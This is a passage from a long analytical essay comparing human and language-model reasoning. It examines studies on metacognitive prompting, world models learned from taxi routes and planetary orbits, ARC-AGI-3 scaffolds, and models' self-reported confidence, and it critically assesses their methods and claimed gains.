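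People did better on the grids with rules, while networks that had practised on many similar grids did slightly better on the matched ones. People also beat the networks on seven of the eight kinds of rule, even though people got only a short explanation of the game and each network had trained on the kind of grid it was tested on. The researchers produced the matched grids with another neural network, which might have made those grids easier for networks to predict, but that wouldn't explain why people did so well on the rules.

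This is evidence that people look for simple rules where the networks rely on finer statistical regularities. It is weaker evidence against the idea that human abilities come from learned expectations, because people may have acquired their preference for rules over a lifetime of drawing, reading and playing games, while these networks had seen only tiles. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the preference is innate or learned. The game also didn't test whether players reflected on what they were doing, since someone can see half a rectangle and click where the rest should be without considering how to approach the problem.

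Learned expectations and metacognition could both help explain human generalisation. Griffiths and colleagues, in *Doing more with less*, credit people's versatility to both, and Wang counts monitoring one's own learning among the human forms of learning to learn. For example, a person may have learned from many tasks that rereading a question helps, and now do it by habit.

### Which parts of the causal claim experiments support

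The best-supported claim is that directing people's thinking can help them apply what they already know to a new problem. A one-sentence hint helped students who otherwise differed from the rest only by chance. Comparing examples also helped, but only briefly. In both cases someone else chose the method, so these experiments are better evidence that controlling one's thinking well would help than that people ordinarily do so.

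Experiments also support the narrower claim that children who are taught to plan and monitor their work do better at school than children who aren't. The broader claim is that such lessons help in unfamiliar subjects. The closest controlled evidence on this comes from other kinds of training and is mostly negative.

The evidence that better metacognition makes people generalise better is still largely correlational. Eberhart and colleagues cite two large reviews that found small associations between young children's metacognition and their school performance, one of them after controlling for intelligence. Even with that control, differences in knowledge could explain the association. A child who knows a lot about fractions will more easily notice that an answer looks wrong, and the same knowledge could also earn her better marks.

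People plausibly handle new combinations by breaking the problem into parts and checking their progress, but there is little direct evidence for this. The experiments on invented languages didn't vary either habit, and Lake and Baroni's network learned to do the same task after enough practice. A stronger test would teach one group only to plan and monitor their work while another group spent the same time on something else. Weeks later, both groups would get problems in a subject new to them, without being reminded of the lessons.

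## How language models' reasoning differs from people's, and what written guidance changes

It is easier to teach a language model to plan and monitor without teaching it anything else than it is to do the same with people, because a researcher can put advice about how to approach a problem into the prompt without changing what the model has learned. Li and colleagues ran such an experiment after comparing models' reasoning traces with those of people thinking aloud. They released the study in November 2025. The latest version, from November 2026, has far more data from people and reports much smaller gains.

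### What the study counted

The researchers drew on theories in cognitive science to list 28 elements that a reasoning trace might contain. Four are qualities that should hold throughout, such as logical coherence. Five are metacognitive controls: self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do), awareness of the context, choosing a strategy, managing goals, and evaluating progress. Seven are ways of organising information, such as in sequence, in a hierarchy or by cause and effect. The other twelve are operations, including decomposition and integration, verification of single steps, backtracking, forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal), and selective attention (picking out the details that matter). The maze experiments measured something close to selective attention, namely which obstacles people kept in mind.

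The 192,212 model traces come from 16 text models, one model that takes audio, and one public collection of traces about images. Other models had rewritten some of the traces in that collection. More than half of the text problems are algorithmic, meaning a fixed procedure gives the answer. Only 237 of roughly 10,600 are dilemmas, in which no option satisfies everyone.

To compare models with people on equal terms, Li and colleagues wrote 30 new problems that need no special knowledge. Ten are story problems, such as a calculation about distance and speed. Ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are case analyses with several parties and no clear goal. The researchers recruited 240 people online, gave each 1 to 13 problems, and recorded them thinking aloud. After dropping recordings with no real attempt, they had 1,346 traces from 236 people. Fifteen of the text models answered the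 same problems.

GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, marked the passages where each element occurred and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Two people who had scored some pilot traces by hand checked its work while the researchers adjusted its instructions over several rounds. Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers corrected the scores for length. A score of 2 becomes about 2.6 in a trace of 100 words and about 1.7 in a trace of 1,000 words.

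One of the diagnosis problems concerns a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person. A participant and a small model, Olmo-3-7B, both attributed the trouble to a mismatch in communication styles. The participant reached this conclusion by asking why slow replies hurt her, and planned what to do if she still felt hurt after a calm talk. The model set a goal of working out what was going on and broke the situation into parts, in a trace more than twice as long as hers.

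### Failure is easier to see in people's reasoning

In both people and models, correct traces contain more elements than incorrect ones, and largely the same elements are associated with success. The associations are strongest for forward chaining, selective attention, decomposition, and building complex ideas from simpler ones. People and models therefore succeed in similar ways, at least as far as the labels show, although their failures differ.

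People's reasoning tends to be less coherent when they get the answer wrong. The score for logical coherence was 77% higher in people's correct traces than in their incorrect ones, and the gap for models was less than a quarter as large. On the case analyses, GPT-4.1 rated coherence as clearly present in 99% of model traces and 54% of human ones. Li and colleagues suggest that language models by default produce text that is coherent from one sentence to the next, whether or not the reasoning is sound. If so, someone who reads a model's trace to decide whether to trust the answer should give little weight to its coherence.

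Metacognitive controls made up 25% of people's reasoning in incorrect traces and 17% in correct ones, mainly because people who failed made more remarks about themselves, such as "I am not good at this type of problems." These participants noticed that they were struggling but still did not solve the problem. In models, by contrast, the share of verification was 71% smaller in incorrect traces than in correct ones, and the share of progress evaluation was 44% smaller.

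The comparison pools story problems with case analyses, so it doesn't show that more checking would have corrected the models' answers. Models check much less on case analyses, and if they also get more of those wrong, the mix of problems could produce part of the gap. The finding about coherence has a similar weakness, because GPT-4.1 judged both the coherence of a trace and whether its answer was right, and it may have marked down a rambling transcript on both counts.

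### What models stop doing when they can't check the answer

An ill-structured problem has unclear goals, several possible solutions and no simple check of the answer. The table shows how the scores for six elements changed from story problems, which are well-structured, to case analyses, which are ill-structured.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Managing goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
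| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evaluating progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verifying steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Choosing a strategy | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| Awareness of the context | +0.66 | +0.79 |

On the ill-structured problems, people kept track of their goals and their own limits slightly more, and models did so less. The difference was larger for checking, which people kept up almost unchanged and models largely dropped. But metacognition as a whole did not decline in the models. Two of the five controls, choosing a strategy and awareness of the context, rose in both groups, and rose more in the models. Because people's increases in tracking goals and limits were small, the evidence that models do this less is stronger than the evidence that people do it more.

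Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Developers often use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where redoing a calculation helps. Models trained this way could learn to recompute habitually, which is of little use when a city council has to choose between a new tram line and a park. This explanation fits the data, but they didn't vary the models' training to test it.

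Researchers' priorities may contribute. Of 1,598 papers on language model reasoning that the team retrieved, 54% deliberately targeted verification, 24% goal management and 13% self-awareness. The team searched using the names of the elements, so these percentages describe the retrieved papers, not the whole field.

### Starting to solve before representing the problem

Model traces most often start with forward chaining, which came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% of those on diagnosis problems. The pattern most closely associated with success on both types starts instead with selective attention, in which the model picks out the relevant features and constraints.

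The first version of the study includes an example from a well-known puzzle about whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. One participant noticed that the missing corners are the same colour and that every domino covers one black and one white square, so the task is impossible. His trace was 166 tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, often a word). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, produced a trace of 7,632 tokens in which it counted squares along the diagonal, expressed doubt about its count and started again.

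Forward chaining is one of the best predictors of a correct answer. On story problems, where the method is usually obvious, successful reasoning by both people and models begins with it. But it seems to be a poor way to start on problems where it isn't yet clear what matters.

Li and colleagues compare the successful traces to those of the physics experts who sorted problems by the law that would solve them. Like the card-sorting studies, this comparison doesn't show whether a good start causes success. A model may start by picking out the right details because it already understands the problem, and that understanding may also be why it succeeds. Testing this would require making models start differently and seeing whether they do better.

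### Earlier prompts that told models how to reason

Researchers had been telling models how to reason since 2022, when they found that a few worked examples with the steps written out helped models solve harder problems. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. Another group found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" worked almost as well without any examples. Some early prompts drew on psychology. Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models*, wrote reasoning steps based on theories of how people understand metaphors, so that the model would work out the unstated ideas behind a metaphor before choosing a paraphrase.

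Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, first examined the errors GPT-3 made when prompted with "Let's think step by step". It answered 46 of 100 school mathematics problems wrongly, misunderstanding the problem in 27 cases, skipping a step in 12 and miscalculating in 7. The researchers then replaced that prompt with one asking the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. A longer version also asked it to write down the relevant quantities and calculate intermediate results carefully.

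| Prompt | GPT-3's average accuracy on six arithmetic tests |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.4% |
| Plan, then carry out the plan | 72.9% |
| The same, with quantities and intermediate results | 76.7% |
| Four or eight worked examples | 77.6% |

Asking the model for the quantities without a plan did worse than "Let's think step by step", so the plan seems to have mattered. But on one of the tests, the longer planning prompt scored only about 3 points above "Let's think step by step", while having the model answer ten times and taking the most common answer added about 14 points to either prompt. The planning prompts were meant to reduce skipped steps and miscalculation, but misunderstanding was the most common cause of error.

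Other prompts asked more explicitly for metacognition. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Metacognition-Enhanced Few-Shot Prompting With Positive Reinforcement*, had models reflect on their thinking about each example and gave them encouraging feedback, which improved classification on two datasets. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes Wang and Zhao's "metacognitive prompting", which uses handwritten prompts modelled on the stages of human metacognition. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024), such methods show that prompts can elicit monitoring and control without changing the model's architecture.

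With all these prompts, a person decides in advance how the model should reason. *Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) gives part of that decision to the model, which picks from a list of reasoning modules, such as critical thinking or working step by step, assembles them into a structure for the task, and follows it. On hard reasoning tests, this improved the results of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, by as much as 32% over chain-of-thought prompting. Structures that one model composed also worked for others. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (NeurIPS 2025) describes a related design in which the model can call on a few reasoning operations from cognitive psychology as if they were tools, although it carries out each operation itself. This raised scores on standard mathematics tests.

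Developers then began to build this advice into training. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling models to "think step by step" still helped. Models without this training improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more, so they sometimes failed on questions they had previously got right every time. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. Within about three years, the instruction had become nearly worthless as general advice for the newer models.

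### Turning successful traces into instructions

Li and colleagues tested their guidance on reasoning models, and they gave more specific advice than "think step by step". They call the method test-time reasoning guidance, because it works while the model is in use and needs no further training. The guidance comes from the traces themselves:

1. GPT-4.1 marks where each element begins and ends in a trace.
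2. A program links the elements according to their positions. If one passage comes after another, the link is "next". If one encloses the other, the link is "contains". If they cover nearly the same words, the link is "parallel".
3. For each type of problem, the program calculates how strongly each element and link goes with a correct answer.
4. It selects the structure of seven elements that is most strongly associated with success.
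5. It writes this structure out as a numbered list of elements, followed by the links between them.
6. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, receives the list with descriptions of the problem types and writes instructions that explain how to carry out each element on that type of problem.
7. The researchers insert a problem into the instructions for its type and give the result to the model they are testing.

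The measure in the third step is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln [P(element and correct) / (P(element) × P(correct))] ÷ −ln P(element and correct)

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. For example, if 50 of 100 traces are correct, and an element occurs in 40 traces, 30 of them correct, its NPMI is ln(0.3 / 0.2) ÷ −ln 0.3, or about 0.34. An element that occurs in every trace scores 0, however important it may be, because its presence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Logical coherence is roughly in this position in the models' case analyses, where it scores 0.04, compared with 0.48 in people's.

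The finished prompts range from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. The dilemma prompt has three phases. The model first isolates the values, people and constraints that create the conflict, and sets aside details that stir emotion but don't affect the choice. Next it builds an account of the dilemma, generates a range of possible responses, orders judgements that depend on one another and chooses a way to resolve the conflict. In the last phase it examines the decisive details while checking that the whole is consistent. Each element comes with a goal and five concrete actions.

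The dilemma prompt leaves out managing goals, self-awareness, evaluating progress and verifying steps, all of which models use less on case analyses than on story problems. Some of its listed actions involve a kind of monitoring, such as changing the approach if it fails. Li and colleagues argue that guidance helps most where models' monitoring falls short of people's, but a gain on dilemmas is hard to credit to restored monitoring when most of the prompt is about other things.

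### How much the guidance helped

For each of 15 models and 11 types of problem, the researchers took 50 problems, half of which the model had originally answered correctly, and compared its accuracy with and without guidance. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the models split into three groups of five by overall accuracy.

| Models | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas | Case analyses | Design |
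|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 | +8.4 | +2.0 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +5.6 | −6.4 |
| All fifteen | +0.9 | +2.6 | +4.4 | +10.0 | +5.9 | −2.7 |

The study's text gives the average gain on well-structured problems as 1.6 points, but its table gives 2.6, which matches the average of the table's figures for the three well-structured types. The uncertainty is about 1 point either way, so across all the models the difference in gain between well-structured and ill-structured problems is not large.

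Guidance raised the strongest models' accuracy from 59.0% to 64.3%. They gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, but much of that gain came from dilemmas. The average gain on case analyses and design problems was 5.2 points, slightly less than the 5.9 on well-structured problems. So the claim that guidance is most useful on ill-structured problems holds more clearly for dilemmas than for ill-structured problems in general. Guidance also lowered the strongest models' accuracy on logic puzzles by 4 points and had no clear effect on choices between a fixed set of options.

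The weakest group of models lost accuracy, and the two smallest models lost the most (13.1 and 9.5 points). Li and colleagues think that following a plan in several phases is itself demanding, so a model that can barely solve the problem has no capacity left to follow one. Cognitive load theory describes novices in a similar way. But a model's size and accuracy don't reliably predict the effect. Olmo-3-7B, in the weakest group, gained 6.7 points, a larger gain than four of the five strongest models had. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, in the same group, lost 22.7 points on well-structured problems and gained 21.3 on ill-structured ones.

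### How the claim shrank

The November 2025 version reported improvements of up to 66.7% on complex problems, but that was the relative change for one small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on diagnosis problems alone. A relative change can look large when the starting score is low, and by the accuracy figures in the latest version, this model solved only six of the 84 diagnosis problems (7.1%). In the new experiment, guidance lowered its score on diagnosis problems by 4 points and its overall average by 8.

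The version that Li and colleagues listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the improvement as up to 26.7%. In the November 2025 version, 26.7% is the average relative gain across models on case analyses. That version left out design problems because every model scored zero on them with guidance.

The way the researchers chose problems may also have inflated the early results. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any dilemma, and the researchers pick 25 that it solved and 25 that it didn't, so its starting score is 50%. If they ask again without guidance, it will solve about 40 of the 50, an apparent gain of 30 points. A model with a 20% chance would appear to lose 30 points. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour strong models and penalise weak ones, which is the pattern the study reports.

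The first version appears to have measured change from a starting score that the selection had fixed near half. The latest version improves on this. The strongest group scores 59.0% without guidance, so the researchers must have graded unguided answers again. The distortion should be gone if they also had the models produce new answers, but some of it remains if they only regraded the old ones.

### Whether the gain comes from better reasoning

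The largest gains are on problems without a checkable answer, where the grading is weakest. GPT-4.1 counted an answer as correct if it was at least as good as a reference answer. For problems with a known answer, the reference was that answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference for the rest, and it also wrote the guidance.

The researchers used the same comparison to build the guidance for dilemmas and to test it. They counted a trace as "successful" if GPT-4.1 rated its answer at least as good as Sonnet's. They extracted the structure of these traces, Sonnet turned it into instructions, and GPT-4.1 compared the resulting answers with Sonnet's again. A model that follows the instructions might reason better about dilemmas. It might also write answers more like Sonnet's, with the same attention to affected parties and irreversible consequences, and GPT-4.1 might prefer them for that reason.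 The data can't separate these possibilities, but they could be separated by having people grade the answers without knowing which ones came with guidance.

This objection doesn't apply to the well-structured problems, where the strongest models gained 5.9 points with an uncertainty of 1.6. That gain is smaller than the one on dilemmas but much easier to trust.

It is less clear which part of the guidance produced the improvement, because Li and colleagues compared guidance only with no guidance. The prompts also identify the type of problem, include hundreds of words of sensible advice and prescribe a format for the answer. Any of these might help regardless of which seven elements the prompt includes or how it orders them. The researchers could have compared the successful structure with the structure that models typically use, or with the same seven elements in a random order. A one-line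 request for a plan would also have been a useful comparison, since Meincke and colleagues found that a generic instruction adds almost nothing to a reasoning model's performance.

All fifteen models have public weights. Most are small or medium-sized, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026. The study left out commercial models because their developers show users only summaries of the traces. Stronger models benefited more in the study, and if that trend continued, the strongest models would gain more still. But the gains could also shrink, because step-by-step prompts stopped helping once models had learned to reason that way without them.

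The test problems also came from the collection that had supplied the successful traces, so at best they were new examples of familiar types. The models didn't have to recognise the type either, because the researchers had labelled each problem and chosen the matching instructions. The hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment gave similar help to the students who had read about the fortress. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models can follow a successful structure but rarely choose the right one unaided. To test wider generalisation, researchers could leave out one type of problem when deriving the structures, then give a model problems of that type with all the remaining sets of instructions and let it decide which, if any, to use.

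## Whether language models build usable models of unfamiliar problems

Instructions about how to reason don't help much if a language model misrepresents the problem it is working on. Correct answers don't rule this out, because a system can predict what happens next without having worked out why. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict almost exactly where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravity gave the same predictions, but people could also use it to answer questions about force and mass that they couldn't answer from Kepler's shapes. A system with a mental model in Craik's sense should also be able to answer new questions, so researchers can test for a mental model by asking the system such questions.

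### Legal moves and accurate maps

Researchers often test whether a network has learned a game or a map by checking that the moves it predicts are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can do well on this test without using any information about the board. For example, in a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

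They proposed two stricter tests, compression and distinction. Compression tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, as it should if it tracks the position. Distinction tests whether, when the sequences lead to different positions, the network allows some continuations after one but not the other.

They tried these tests on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated millions of routes from records of taxi rides, wrote each one as a list of directions, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. They also tested the networks with detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones.

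| Routes in the training data | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes after random changes to street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

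The first network found the shortest route for 97% of the journeys it hadn't seen in training. But it rarely treated two routes to the same place as equivalent, and after a single wrong turn it often couldn't find the destination. It behaved like someone following memorised directions without knowing the street layout.

The third network did much better, but it still failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions and others needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, and that its errors weren't just occasional mistakes.

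Language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues for each set. It scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model treats such sets alike.

### A good map and a lost driver

A network may have a good map but lose track of its position on it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network that had learned from random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. The network also used its map to choose moves. When they altered the activity to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination, the network chose the move that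 would have been right from that false position in 93% of 200 test scenes. When they inserted random intersections instead, it did so in 8%.

The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the network may then choose a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's actual location. This happened mostly on long rides while the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation the training data almost never included. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the map-drawing test, so the network was partly failing to generalise to longer problems.

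Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the success rate on the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Many failures remained, so either the correction was too crude or something else also goes wrong.

This defence covers only the random-walk network. In the networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, so the original conclusion seems right for them. Two of the three networks were the same size, and of those only the one trained on random walks had a good map. Networks may learn less about their surroundings from examples of a task done well than from exploration.

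### Predicting orbits without using gravity

In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues tested transfer more directly, by training a network on one task and then giving it others. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then made 100 small datasets in which the answers depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer had organised its knowledge around these quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for similar physical situations. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

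The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times.

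Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well but transfer badly. When researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it had learned little beyond what it needed to predict moves. It often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right.

They also did a small test of three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models had been trained on a great deal of physics, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Their failure resembles that of Gick and Holyoak's students, who remembered the fortress story but didn't think to use it.

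### Objections to the orbit study

Retraining a network changes it, so the test may destroy what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment without changing the network's weights, training only a simple formula to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 new sets of orbits, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to that data.

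Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network had learned the physics poorly, and the readout's correlation was about 0.2. Full retraining raised this to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the answer during retraining.

These are good reasons not to treat retraining as a neutral test. But being able to read the force from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it to make predictions. Beckmann and colleagues tested this for the taxi network by altering its activity, which makes their evidence stronger. Retraining is also one of the main ways people adapt networks to new tasks. If ordinary retraining erases the physics a network has learned, that physics won't help much with those tasks.

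Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. Given a long stretch of the orbit, the network fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of Newton's forces. Transformers can therefore learn the mechanics, but in this case the researchers already knew the answer and had to choose a design that favoured it.

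### Games that nobody has seen

The taxi and orbit networks each learned one domain from millions of examples, whereas a person in an unfamiliar situation has to build a model from a few observations. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues that human-like adaptability requires this ability, and that new games test it well because a machine can't have learned their rules in advance.

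The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its co-founder François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that each game's first level is easy and later levels combine what the player has learned. In automated checks, random play had to fail on every level after the first, even with a million moves.

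Scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. *Schema* (2026) describes a formula in which later levels count for more and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit for that level. There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 each. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, usually in a few minutes. A score of 100% means matching the human baseline throughout, which not every player would do.

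| Date in 2026 | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Hidden | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.33% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol with the Schema scaffold | Public | 95.35% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | Hidden | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | Hidden | 99.9% |

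In the September results, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December with the same kind of setup.

### How much the scaffold did

All the best scores relied on a scaffold, but some scaffolds supplied much more of the problem-solving method than others. Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, requires the model to first decide which parts of the grid are objects. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Zeng and colleagues reran any game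 that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which favours their system but can't account for most of such a large gain.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that prescribes no such method but preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar settings had helped GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize observed that Astra described the games with logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. Astra did this unprompted, whereas Schema's designers had required something like it.

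A weaker model can also do well with a scaffold. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, entered a compressed model with public weights in the foundation's competition, which barred internet access and limited computing power. Its agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Faisal gives the winning team's final score as 72.56%.

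To match people's efficiency on these games, a system probably needs some model that predicts what its actions will do. It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Developers could also have trained models on games resembling the 25 public ones. If they did, the high scores show generalisation to new games of a familiar type, which is still much more than any model managed in March.

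The early scores may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The text versions couldn't preserve all the spatial logic, so they may have been easier. But the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in making sense of the grid rather than in discovering rules.

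### Writing a small program for the situation

Schema's programs describe rules that always work the same way, but everyday problems also require people to reason about what they don't know. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) proposes that people build a small, temporary model for each situation. It imitates this with a language model that writes a program that includes chance (a probabilistic program). Like a construal, the program contains only what seems relevant.

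Here is an invented example. The Red team beat the Blue team in a raft race, but Blue's raft had a leak. Who would win a rematch with sound rafts? The process has three steps:

1. The language model writes down assumptions as code. Each team is strong or weak with equal probability. A strong team beats a weak one, and equal teams each have a 50% chance. A leak makes a strong team perform like a weak one.
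2. A separate program runs this code many times and discards the runs in which Red lost the first race.
3. It counts how often Red wins the rematch in the remaining runs.

Red wins about 58% of the rematches. Without the leak, Red would win 75%, because its earlier victory would have been better evidence that Blue was weak. The language model supplies the background knowledge, such as how a leak affects a raft, and the program ensures that the conclusions follow from it.

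The researchers compared the programs' answers with people's judgements about invented sports stories, some of which introduced new and unexpected details. The programs matched people's judgements more closely than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned step by step. This supports the idea that people reason with small models built for the problem at hand, although matching people's judgements doesn't make an answer correct. If the language model leaves out something important, such as a change in the Red team's crew, the program will give a coherent answer to the wrong problem. The scaffold tells the language model to write a program, so these results don't show that it would model the problem without being told to.

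### Right once and right every time

By late 2026 the best models could do things that very few people can, but they still made mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) around these easy questions, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of its 544 questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when models got credit only for answering consistently correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

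Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. Still, someone who relies on a model every day needs it to be right every time, and accuracy on a single try overstates how well it meets that need.

The comparison with people is also less lopsided than the exam's name suggests. People working with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad got 90.8% of the original questions right, typically in about a minute, and the best models score higher than that on a single try. Even that figure overstates human ability, because the exam left out every question that more than one of its four human testers got wrong. No one answered the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

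A model can solve hard problems and still have these weaknesses. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had been trying to solve since the 1970s. A proof starts from definitions that are already written down, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 first has to work out what the coloured cells represent. The exam results suggest a similar difficulty, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

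## Whether language models can judge their own answers and act on the judgement

A model that gets 97% of easy questions right would be much more useful if it could pick out the other 3%. It could then check those answers, ask for help or decline to answer. This takes monitoring to tell doubtful answers from sound ones, and control to treat them differently.

### What a model's stated confidence is worth

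The easiest way to test monitoring is to ask a model how sure it is, which can work very well on trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had two kinds of model answer 100 questions and give a confidence score with each answer. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 for one and 0.94 for the other, but these figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight mistakes. Rewording the request for confidence, with the answers unchanged, moved the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and changed 4% to 9% of decisions based on a cut-off of 0.8.

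Another common method is to ask the model the same question several times and trust an answer it gives repeatedly. This did worse in the same test (0.77 and 0.79), because a model can repeat a mistake. For six of the 17 wrong answers, all three extra attempts produced the same answer.

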